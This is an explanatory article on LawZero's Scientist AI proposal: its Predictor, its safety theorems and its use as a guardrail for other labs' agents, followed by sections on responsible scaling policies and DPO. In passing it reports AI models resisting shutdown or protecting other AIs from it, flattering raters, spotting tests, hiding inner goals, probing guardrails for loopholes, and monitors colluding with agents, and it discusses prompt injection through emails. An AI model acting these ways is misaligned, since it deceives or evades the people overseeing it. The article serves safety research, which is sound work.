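ARIA's gatekeeper needed a formal specification of safety, which engineers can write for a power grid but probably not for a chatbot. Yoshua Bengio helped write the paper that set out guaranteed safe AI, but in an April 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he called it "essentially impossible" to write a formula for harm where people and society are involved. Bengio's LawZero instead wants to train an AI system that estimates how likely a harm is from a plain-English description of it. LawZero hopes people could trust the estimates because the system would have no goals that a false estimate could serve.

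*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to the general-purpose agents that the leading companies are building. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) worked out the mathematics of the Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor, and argued that training would very rarely produce a dangerous one.

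### Where unwanted goals come from

LawZero thinks both main stages of today's training can give a model goals that nobody chose. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate human writing. People wrote most of that text while pursuing their own goals, so a model that imitates it well may reproduce those goals.

In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters approve of. Developers don't ask for flattery, but Bengio pointed out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that a flattering answer often gets a better rating than a true one. Rewarding completed tasks can similarly favour behaviour that keeps the system running, because a system that has been shut down can't complete anything. LawZero calls goal-directed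 behaviour that the designers never specified "implicit agency".

It isn't clear how much each stage contributes. Some models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. In the April interview, Bengio blamed imitation for this, because people protect others like themselves and it is hard to see how protecting another AI would earn a reward. But the September post also attributes cooperation between agents to reward, since agents with overlapping goals do better by working together. LawZero doesn't need to settle the question, because its design replaces both stages.

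Bengio accepts that nobody can be sure the labs' current methods will fail. He argues for an alternative because even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, and because the labs are patching problems one at a time in models that are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

### Claims and facts in the training data

An ordinary language model trained on a flat-Earth website learns to write similar text. Before training, LawZero would turn every source into statements that are either true or false, a step it calls contextualisation. A line from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ would become a record that the Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even if the Society's claim is false. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become a true statement if the record names the person who said it.

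LawZero calls these records communication acts and attaches the source, venue and date to each one. A second format is for facts, meaning direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. Anything else counts as a communication act.

The boundary between verified facts and claims is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is a conclusion drawn from many measurements and a theory. Elsewhere they treat scientific theories that people have written about as claims. They state what contextualisation has to achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

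The factual format also covers hypotheses. Whenever the Predictor trains on a record that somebody claimed X, it also has to estimate the probability that X is true. This trains it to use the factual format even in history or psychology, where the data are almost entirely people's claims. Users can later ask in the same format whether X is true, and the answer should be an estimate of how likely X is to be true, not a guess at what somebody would say about it.

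### What the Predictor learns to estimate

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves once all the data have been taken into account:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the query and D_n is the dataset of n records. P_0 is the prior, which gives probabilities before any data arrive. LawZero suggests a prior over causal models of the world that favours those with short descriptions.

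Suppose a new drug has a 30% chance of working (the numbers here are invented) and its manufacturer announces that it works. If the company would say this about 90% of drugs that work and 80% of those that don't, the announcement raises the probability only to about 33%. A successful clinical trial would raise it from 30% to 79%, if such trials succeed for 90% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones. If a hundred newspapers copy the announcement, the probability should hardly move, but a model that learns by imitation would have a hundred more examples of the claim to imitate.

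Developers would train the Predictor by reducing a score J, which is zero only if the Predictor gives the posterior's answer to every query. They could use the same kinds of neural network and gradient descent that the labs use now. Bengio and colleagues list the properties that J must have but don't settle on one formula. They call a Predictor honest if it matches the posterior, meaning that its answers depend only on the evidence and the prior. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

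One objection is that nobody can compute this posterior, because that would require weighing every possible causal model of the world. The accuracy results apply only as data and compute grow without limit, and they assume that training converges on the posterior for the questions people actually ask. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real system can leave a margin for error and refuse to answer when it is very uncertain. They add that an approximation error doesn't by itself reward the Predictor for steering the world. This is a fair answer to the worry about hidden goals, but the paper gives no error rate for any finite amount of training, so readers can't judge from it how often a real Predictor would be confidently wrong.

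### The Explainer

A single pass through the network gives a quick estimate. For harder questions, LawZero adds a trained model called the Explainer, which proposes hypotheses that might be relevant to the answer. The Predictor then estimates how likely each hypothesis is and how likely the answer would be if that hypothesis were true.

Suppose someone asks whether a flight will be late, and the Explainer proposes "there will be a storm at the airport". The Predictor gives the storm a 20% chance. It puts the chance of a delay at 80% with a storm and 10% without one. The combined estimate is

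0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

In practice, the Explainer would propose several sets of hypotheses, and the system would average their results. The system can also show the user the hypotheses it used.

The Explainer is also used in training. If the Predictor's quick answer is 5% and its reasoning about storms gives 24%, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, and J should penalise the inconsistency. LawZero hopes this will make it hard for a system to give a plausible explanation that is unrelated to its answer. Conjecture also wanted reasoning that people can read, but LawZero is willing to leave the network that produces each probability as a black box.

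### Training that ignores the effects of an answer

A forecaster can be accurate by changing the world to fit the forecast. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio thinks earlier proposals for a purely question-answering AI had this weakness because they assumed that developers would reward the system for good predictions in the future. Such a system might do better by acquiring more computers or making the world easier to predict.

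LawZero therefore requires "consequence invariance", meaning that training may never reward an answer for its effects. The Predictor can learn to forecast what would happen if it gave a particular answer, but its score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Developers may include what happened after release in the data used to train a later Predictor.

This rules out some ordinary commercial practices. A company couldn't release two versions of the Predictor and keep the one whose forecasts turned out better, or the one that customers liked more. That would select a Predictor for its effects, even if those effects appeared nowhere in the training code.

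The formal requirement is a kind of symmetry. If future events are shuffled in a way that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, training has to treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. The paper's example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that partly depends on the published forecast. A Predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting "up" whenever it is below 10 and "down" whenever it is above. If up and down are mirror images, a Predictor with the required symmetry can't do this, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10.

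It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They add that the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse, and that the requirement is hard to check by watching a system's behaviour.

Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict, however the Predictor was trained. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a 95% chance if it is high, because customers then rush to withdraw their money. Either 2% or 95% would be accurate if published, so choosing between them also means choosing between futures. LawZero leaves this choice to the surrounding code, which it calls the scaffold. The scaffold has to follow written rules that people can audit, and one such rule could be to pick the forecast with less predicted harm. In other cases, no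 forecast is consistent with its own effects. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam may lead drivers to avoid the road, which prevents the jam. The scaffold would then publish whichever forecast comes closest to being consistent.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate the risk of harm from the Predictor's own answers. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to a harm the designers have listed. The scaffold compares the 30% with the risk if no answer is given. If that risk were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would refuse.

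Everything then depends on whether the harm estimates are right. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with this check in place, using it raises the odds of the listed harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem says that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on sorting all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same score J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band among the random networks from which training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band.

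The proof is short. In each band, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit.

Suppose, for example, that a harmful plan works only if the Predictor underestimates the danger of 20 particular answers. Suppose also that in each band, one Predictor in ten makes each of these errors, and that the errors are independent. Then R_shell is 10^-20. Even if training makes dangerous Predictors a million times more common within their band, the probability of getting one is at most 10^-14.

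Now suppose that all 20 errors have the same cause. A Predictor that makes one of them makes them all, so R_shell may be near 0.1. The bound then allows a 10% chance of a dangerous Predictor even if training doesn't favour such Predictors. If training makes dangerous Predictors ten times as common, the bound rises to 100% and no longer limits the risk.

The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot whose safety check has to fail on 100 messages to each of 100 users before the listed harm occurs. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. According to the paper, this figure is merely illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single mistaken belief, for instance about how easily a chatbot can influence lonely people, could lower the harm estimate for most of those messages. Neural networks are useful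 because what they learn in one case carries over to similar cases, and their mistakes carry over too.

An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound for each band:

fraction of dangerous Predictors ≤ exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

The first three terms make danger more likely. K measures how far training happens to favour dangerous Predictors, K_μ measures any bias in the starting networks, and N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. In the last term, d is roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns become rare as d grows. The paper expects dΨ to be far larger than the other terms, but warns that this advantage can collapse if many networks can make the harmful errors with little effect on J, and a shared mistaken belief could be such an error.

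Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Almost none of the random starting networks would be as accurate as a trained Predictor, so researchers can't estimate R_shell for accurate Predictors just by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

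A simpler result does not depend on C_bad being small. With enough compute, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and if the posterior's harm estimates are good enough, the finished system is safe. This result does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### Could a goal still hide inside the network?

Training might produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues a goal it was never rewarded for pursuing. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous inner optimiser would have to either let its plans appear in the Explainer's hypotheses, where people may notice them, or make the Predictor underestimate harm across many queries. J penalises such underestimation, and they expect it to be rare.

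However, the penalty could be very small. J averages over a huge number of queries, so a Predictor could be wrong about 20 crucial ones with hardly any effect on the average. It helps that LawZero requires training to give real weight to questions about harm. LawZero accepts that a few well-placed errors can fit within a band, but argues that only a tiny share of the possible placements would serve a harmful plan.

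That argument works for accidental errors but is weaker against an inner optimiser. One goal in the network could cause all 20 errors and place each of them where it matters, so multiplying small probabilities together doesn't help. LawZero needs to show that networks with such a goal are rare among equally accurate networks, and that training doesn't favour them. Consequence invariance gives some reason to expect that training doesn't favour them, because it removes the most direct reward for having goals. Evidence that they are rare would have to come from experiments.

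A related problem is called eliciting latent knowledge. A network may contain the information that a plan is dangerous and still give a low estimate of the risk. Developers can't use labelled examples to correct it, because they have none that show what information the network contains. LawZero tries to solve this by stating the Predictor's hypotheses as ordinary English sentences in a format reserved for facts, so people can ask about any of them directly.

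But the network might learn that the factual format means "what well-informed people would say" rather than "what is true". The two meanings give the same answers to most questions, but they differ when well-informed people are mistaken or have been deceived, which is when an independent estimate is most valuable. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the second meaning, because one fact can explain many claims, measurements and translations at once and is therefore simpler to learn. They call this an assumption and propose testing it, for instance by asking the network about the same claim in both formats or in different languages. They also concede that beliefs the network can't express in words would stay hidden.

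### Can it learn about the world without acting in it?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the 2025 proposal, argues that a system that never acts may never learn the right causal model. Data can show that two things occur together, but they often can't show which causes the other, or whether a third thing causes both. People usually find out by intervening. The essay also argues that a lab whose AI can explore will stay ahead of one whose AI can't.

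A commenter replied that even a passive system has clues about what causes what, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The essay's author answered that this would make it a "knowledge indexing AI", not a scientist.

The objection is too strong when applied to the Predictor, because the training data would include the results of randomised trials and laboratory experiments, in which other people have already intervened. But it partly holds for new questions that no experiment has addressed. The 2026 paper deals with this problem by assuming that, as the dataset grows, it reveals everything that observation could reveal about how the world works. Bengio's practical answer is that a good Predictor can also estimate how much developers would learn from an experiment, so they could use it to choose experiments. Developers who used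 it this way would be building an agent.

The same essay points out that a system with no goals can still give dangerous advice. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best plan might begin with building an AI agent. LawZero could reply that the scaffold would estimate the harm from releasing such a plan and might withhold it. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the Predictor can foresee the behaviour of an agent that doesn't exist yet.

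A program could also easily turn the Predictor itself into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then taking the best one. Bengio used to stress that the Predictor isn't an agent but now presents this conversion as part of the plan, because customers want agents. One danger is that searching for the best action will tend to turn up actions whose harm the Predictor underestimates. To address this, Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and training it not to rely on areas where its harm estimates are uncertain. In April Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could cover such an agent, but the July paper covers only the Predictor.

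### What the safety argument leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, people who use an honest Predictor to do harm, or honest mistakes that result from too little data or compute. It applies to one Predictor at a time, so several that interact might be dangerous together. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the results.

A less obvious gap is that the theorem measures risk with the posterior's own probabilities. If nothing in the dataset warns of a new kind of cyberattack, the posterior will give the attack a low probability, and a Predictor that helps somebody carry it out can still count as safe. ARIA's world models could omit hazards too, but people could read the equations. A posterior that exists only as the target of a training process is much harder to inspect.

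Harm can also build up over many answers. The scaffold checks one answer at a time, but a thousand answers that each add a little risk could together exceed the limit for the whole system. The paper says developers would have to check for this separately, and suggests giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

### Has anyone trained one?

By early December 2026, LawZero had not reported a trained Predictor. Its July paper contains no experiments. In late November, the only experimental study on LawZero's research page tested whether existing open-weight models detect changes to their internal activations. The study doesn't test the Predictor's design.

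In April, Bengio agreed that the plan was to build a "scrappy" version soon, and said the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it. LawZero intended to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and also to fine-tune existing models on contextualised data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the guarantees don't cover it, because the theorem is about a Predictor that starts from a random network and an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

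Either experiment could show whether the new objective makes a model more honest without making it less capable. Success with a small model would be weaker evidence about a large one, since a small model may be unable to keep up a coordinated deception. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

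## Scientist AI as a guardrail for other developers' agents

LawZero's Predictor can be useful even if LawZero takes no customers from the frontier labs. It could check what the labs' agents are about to do and stop any action that looks too dangerous. According to Be Giant, the Predictor will first be used this way, on systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, July 2026) put LawZero's staff at roughly 40. For an organisation of that size, building a guardrail is much more realistic than building a rival assistant. An assistant that replaces Claude has to write programs and read contracts about as well as Claude does, whereas a guardrail only has to estimate the consequences of an agent's actions. Customers can keep the model they already like, and one guardrail can cover agents from several labs. But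 estimating consequences may take a lot of ability, and the guardrail has no effect on agents that run without it.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop's computers and proposes to run a script that deletes old customer records. The shop has named permanent loss of customer data as a harm it wants to avoid. The code around the agent holds the command back and sends it to the Predictor, along with the agent's instructions, a record of its actions so far, and the date of the last backup.

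The Predictor estimates the probability of the harm twice. It gives 1 in 500 if the script runs and 1 in 10,000 if the agent does nothing. The guardrail then compares the log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

ln(1/499) − ln(1/9,999) ≈ −6.2 + 9.2 = 3.0

If the threshold is 2, the guardrail blocks the action. It would allow an action that multiplies the odds of harm by up to about 7.4, so the script could run if it raised the risk to 1 in 2,000, but not to 1 in 1,000.

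The guardrail needs both estimates because the shop might lose data whatever the agent does. A limit on the total probability would stop the agent from doing anything while the disks were failing. An action that makes the harm less likely scores zero, so an agent can't use a helpful action to offset a risky one.

A limit on the increase in log-odds, however, can allow a large increase in risk and block a tiny one. An action that raises a risk from 10% to 30% adds only 1.35 to the log-odds and passes, while one that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a hundred million adds 2.3 and doesn't. Most developers would want the opposite, so they would probably have to add a limit on the probability itself.

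Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave the shop with two incomplete copies. Bengio and colleagues wrote their July 2026 rule for the Predictor's own answers, where the alternative is not to answer. They note that cases where holding back is risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for agents needs a cautious default action. ARIA's grid had a backup controller for this purpose, but an agent doing general office work has no obvious equivalent.

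### A cautious bound over plausible hypotheses

The Predictor's estimates could be wrong because the evidence often fits several hypotheses about what the script will do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how a guardrail could stay cautious when nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. If the committee averages its members' estimates of risk, the majority can outweigh a correct warning. If it always adopts the highest estimate, it never underestimates the risk, but on a large committee somebody will object to almost anything. The compromise is to adopt the highest estimate among the members whose theories are still plausible.

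For the shop's script, the hypotheses might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Hypothesis | Probability | Risk of losing data for good |
|---|---|---|
| The script deletes only duplicates | 80% | 0.01% |
| It also deletes current records, but the backup works | 15% | 0.1% |
| It deletes current records and the backup is broken | 5% | 30% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 1.5%, while the cautious estimate is 30%. A guardrail that blocks anything with a risk above 5% would allow the script if it used the average, but block it if it used the cautious estimate.

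A number α between 0 and 1 determines which hypotheses count as plausible. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It keeps every hypothesis in the table when α is 0.01, but when α is 0.1 it drops the hypothesis that the backup is broken, and the cautious estimate falls from 30% to 0.1%.

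The guarantee holds if

α < δ × P_0(true hypothesis)

where P_0 is again the prior. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the cautious estimate, however long the guardrail runs. The proof uses the same reasoning as the gambling example for ARIA's function B. As data come in, the inverse of the true hypothesis's probability never rises on average. The chance that the true hypothesis ever drops below a fraction δ of its starting probability is therefore at most δ.

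This result doesn't need independent data, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. It does assume that the true hypothesis is on the list with a probability above zero, and that the guardrail has the exact probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for independent data, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and predicted risk. This version holds only after enough data have arrived, and a developer can't tell from the proof how much is enough.

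The guarantee can also make a guardrail very hard to satisfy. If the true hypothesis started with a probability of one in a million, 99% confidence requires α to be below one in a hundred million. The guardrail then has to account for almost any hypothesis in which the script ruins the shop.

### The exploding game

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, learning from experience how much reward each one tended to give. If a reward went above a set limit, the game exploded and the agent died, which was meant to imitate situations where profit conflicts with safety. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the cautious guardrail with one that averaged over the hypotheses and one that used the true risk, which a real guardrail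 would not know.

With a small α, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a large α, it also usually underestimated the risk of the actions a guardrail most needs to catch, those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

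These results give little reason to prefer the cautious bound to simple averaging, even though the game was an easy test. The true hypothesis was always on the list, and there were few enough hypotheses for a computer to consider each one. LawZero's 2026 rule is closer to averaging, because the Predictor gives a single estimate that is supposed to take every hypothesis into account. The developer allows for errors by setting a low threshold.

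The 2024 paper also uses the cautious bound to protect the records of harm. "The shop lost data" and "the shop's log shows that it lost data" predict the same observations while the log works, so no amount of evidence from that time can favour the hypothesis that people care about. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both hypotheses. If its designers also count tampering with the log as a harm, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt to tamper.

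### Small risks add up

When the limit was a 10% risk per turn, the agent often died even under the guardrail that used the true risk. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

Much smaller risks add up in the same way if there are enough actions. Suppose every action that the guardrail approves has a one in a million chance of causing harm, and these chances are independent. Over a million actions, which a popular agent might take in a day, the chance of at least one harm is

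1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

To keep the total at 1%, the limit would have to be about one in a hundred million per action. Testing can hardly confirm such a limit. A tester would need about three million approved actions in a row without harm just to be 95% confident that the risk per action is below one in a million.

A threshold on log-odds doesn't solve this. Ten actions that each add 1.0 would all pass a threshold of 2, because the guardrail compares each action with the situation the earlier ones created. Together they add 10, which raises a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 69%.

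Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget to prevent this. They don't say whether a developer should divide the budget among the actions in advance or subtract each action's risk from what remains, or whether the budget should reset after each task. A budget that is spent down and never resets would eventually leave the agent able to take only actions that add no risk, while one that resets every day could let the risk over a year far exceed the budget.

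### What the developer has to provide

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the guardrail would analyse "the actions, responses and history" of other AI systems. A developer would have to supply this data before each action takes effect, and it may include customers' emails or unpublished code. The developer would have to either send the data to someone else's servers or pay for the compute to run the guardrail itself.

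Each check requires at least two estimates, and a hard case also requires hypotheses from the Explainer. If a check takes three seconds, a task with 200 actions takes ten minutes longer. The developer could check only the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, but then somebody has to decide which actions those are.

Somebody also has to choose the harms and the thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues think people should do it. They admit that a definition of harm that held up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. They think a rougher definition will do, because it affects only the guardrail and not how the Predictor learns. This is reasonable for the Predictor, which gets no reward for satisfying the definition. But the agent that the guardrail checks may well be rewarded for finishing tasks, and gaps in the definition would let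 it finish more of them.

LawZero wants the people who use and deploy AI to have this control, instead of the few companies that build it. That makes sense for harms to the user, but not for all harms. A shop has more reason to list the loss of its own customer data than to list damage to a stranger's computer.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will block about 10 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. If an employee spends five minutes on each blocked action, that is 84 hours of work. About 18% of tasks with 200 actions will have at least one false alarm.

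The employee may start approving flagged actions without reading the alarms, since about 99 in 100 are false. The developer may also raise the threshold, and the guardrail will miss more harmful actions. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggested having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent.

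### What the Scientist AI theorem doesn't cover

Even if training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, it doesn't follow that the Predictor can safely supervise another developer's agent.

The theorem covers harms that require many errors, or very large ones. If a single wrongly approved command can wipe the shop's data, one ordinary mistake is enough, however rare coordinated mistakes are.

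The agent can also make the Predictor's rare errors matter more by trying one plan after another until the guardrail approves one. It will tend to find a plan whose risk the Predictor underestimates, just as an agent built from the Predictor would. LawZero could train its own agent to avoid plans with uncertain harm estimates, but it can't do that with Claude or Gemini. The 2024 paper left open how to make sure an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

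Agents also read web pages and emails from strangers, some of whom may want to mislead the guardrail. The theorem doesn't cover such attacks, but Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect some resistance to them. Contextualisation turns an instruction hidden in an email into a record that somebody wrote it, so the Predictor should treat it as evidence about the sender, not as an order. They haven't tested this, and they accept that an attack on the training data or the contextualisation step could still work.

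Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, said in the July statement that the Scientist AI would judge other systems "more accurately and honestly". The theorem gives some support for the claim about honesty, if its assumptions hold, but LawZero has published no measurements to support the claim about accuracy.

### How it differs from existing safety classifiers

Developers already run safety classifiers, which are usually smaller models that score a user's request or a model's answer and block it if the score is too high. Developers typically train them on examples that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. In effect, the classifiers learn to detect text that resembles the harmful examples.

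LawZero's guardrail would instead estimate what happens if an action goes ahead, which can give a different result for the shop's script. The command to delete old records looks like thousands of harmless commands, but whether it does damage depends on the state of the backup. A system that has information about the backup and can reason about it is more likely to detect the problem.

Classifiers have practical advantages, though. They are fast and use little enough compute to run on every message, and developers can measure how often they fail by testing them on labelled examples kept out of training. A forecast is harder to check. If the guardrail blocks an action because of a 1 in 500 risk, nobody finds out what would have happened, and for catastrophes that have never occurred, there are no outcomes to test forecasts against.

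Some developers also have a language model read an agent's actions and flag anything suspicious. This is closer to LawZero's idea, but the monitor learned in the same way as the agent, so it may have picked up the same unwanted goals. Some models have protected other AI systems from being shut down, and the monitor might likewise protect the agent, whereas a Predictor without goals would have no reason to.

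Researchers could compare a classifier, an ordinary language model and the Predictor by giving them the same records of agents at work, setting each to raise the same number of false alarms, and counting the harmful actions each one misses. This experiment has to wait for a trained Predictor. A developer might not have to choose just one of them, since it could run a classifier on every action and save the slower check for actions that are hard to reverse.

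### LawZero's plans for the guardrail

LawZero's managers had not settled on a product by July 2026. Catherine Saine, vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that there were "multiple pathways", and that the immediate goal was a tool to attach to existing models. Saine expected LawZero to work with AI companies to build its method into their existing systems, and named Cohere, a Toronto company valued at US$6.8 billion, as one possible partner. She said LawZero might "at the end" have a completely new model that could compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

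Working with Cohere would show how much the guardrail slows a commercial product and how many harmless actions it blocks. The guardrail wouldn't cover agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google unless those companies or their customers installed it too. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president and executive director, said the staff would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

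The plan had already become more commercial. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Campus Technology, 2025) reported that in June 2025 LawZero intended to start with open-source models and then expand through partnerships with governments or research institutions. It has since secured government funding. Ramadori was seeking money from the Canadian government in July, partly for compute, and in September *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that both countries were backing the organisation. LawZero will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a compute partnership in Canada.

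No developer was known to have deployed the guardrail by early December 2026. LawZero's first working products are due in 2027, so it probably has nothing ready to deploy. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that LawZero will then have to persuade companies such as OpenAI and Google to test and use the guardrail.

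## The case for influencing the labs directly

Even a guardrail may need a lab's cooperation, so many outside researchers would rather try to influence the labs' decisions from the start. They expect a handful of companies to build the systems that matter most. When one of those companies adopts a better way to train or test its models, the improvement reaches the frontier with its next release, and nobody has to build a rival model or persuade customers to switch.

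A change at one lab can also spread to the others. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Researchers at the labs therefore learn about each other's safety work mainly from papers, risk reports and system cards (the documents that labs publish with new models). An outsider who gets one lab to publish a good safety procedure also makes it available to that lab's rivals, although Cotra thinks these documents usually leave out too much detail to be as useful as they could be.

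The obvious weakness is that the lab decides what to adopt, and can later drop it.

### Responsible scaling policies

The best-known idea that the labs have adopted from outsiders is the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. METR, then called ARC Evals, set it out in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In an RSP, a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue.

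METR's example was a model that could help a would-be terrorist with the biology needed to make a weapon. The developer commits in advance to test for this ability. If a model has it, the developer may not deploy the model, even internally, unless it can stop users from getting such help. If the developer can't prevent theft of the model's weights, it must secure them as well as possible and develop no further models with this ability until its security improves. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer was following the policy.

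RSPs were attractive partly because people who disagreed about the danger could support the same policy. Someone who expected dangerous abilities soon would expect the tests to lead to a halt in development, while someone who thought the worry was premature would expect them to find nothing. Both would get what they wanted if the tests were accurate, which METR admitted was not assured. METR also saw RSPs as practice for later regulation and expected voluntary commitments alone to be insufficient.

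Anthropic published the first RSP in the same month as METR's proposal and defined four AI Safety Levels in it, according to AISafety.info. Other companies followed with similar documents under other names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Whether the early policies were strong is debatable, but several developers did adopt the format.

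The labs have been less reliable about promises to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

METR had anticipated this pressure. Its 2023 proposal allowed a developer to keep scaling if the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, which is much harder for a company than saying that circumstances have changed.

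In late 2026, Anthropic's remaining duties are mostly to test, set thresholds and report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which described itself as practice for future RSP obligations, assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act against people's interests on their own initiative. It called that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the exercise had grown into Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic had changed its thresholds for both since the previous report.

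The thresholds still have some force. Anthropic warned prospective investors in its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its RSP's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #193*, 2026). An idea from a small non-profit now determines part of what Anthropic tells investors, even though the policy no longer includes the original promise to pause.

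### Methods that labs can copy

Labs have copied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a Stanford team led by Rafael Rafailov published in 2023 as a simpler way to train a model on human judgements. The usual procedure had two stages. Developers first trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the main model score well with the reward model.

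DPO needs no reward model. For each pair of answers, the developer adjusts the main model to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln r(preferred) − ln r(rejected)])

Here r is the probability that the model gives an answer now, divided by the probability before this training began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. At the beginning both ratios are 1, so the loss is about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the model becomes twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626.

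Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 and reported in 2024 that DPO took less compute and gave better results than the reinforcement learning method Meta had also tried. Meta used a light round of DPO again for Llama 4 in 2025, and OpenAI began offering it to customers who fine-tune its models. In late 2026 DPO is still a standard option in open-source training software, but the leading labs publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell which of their best models depend on it.

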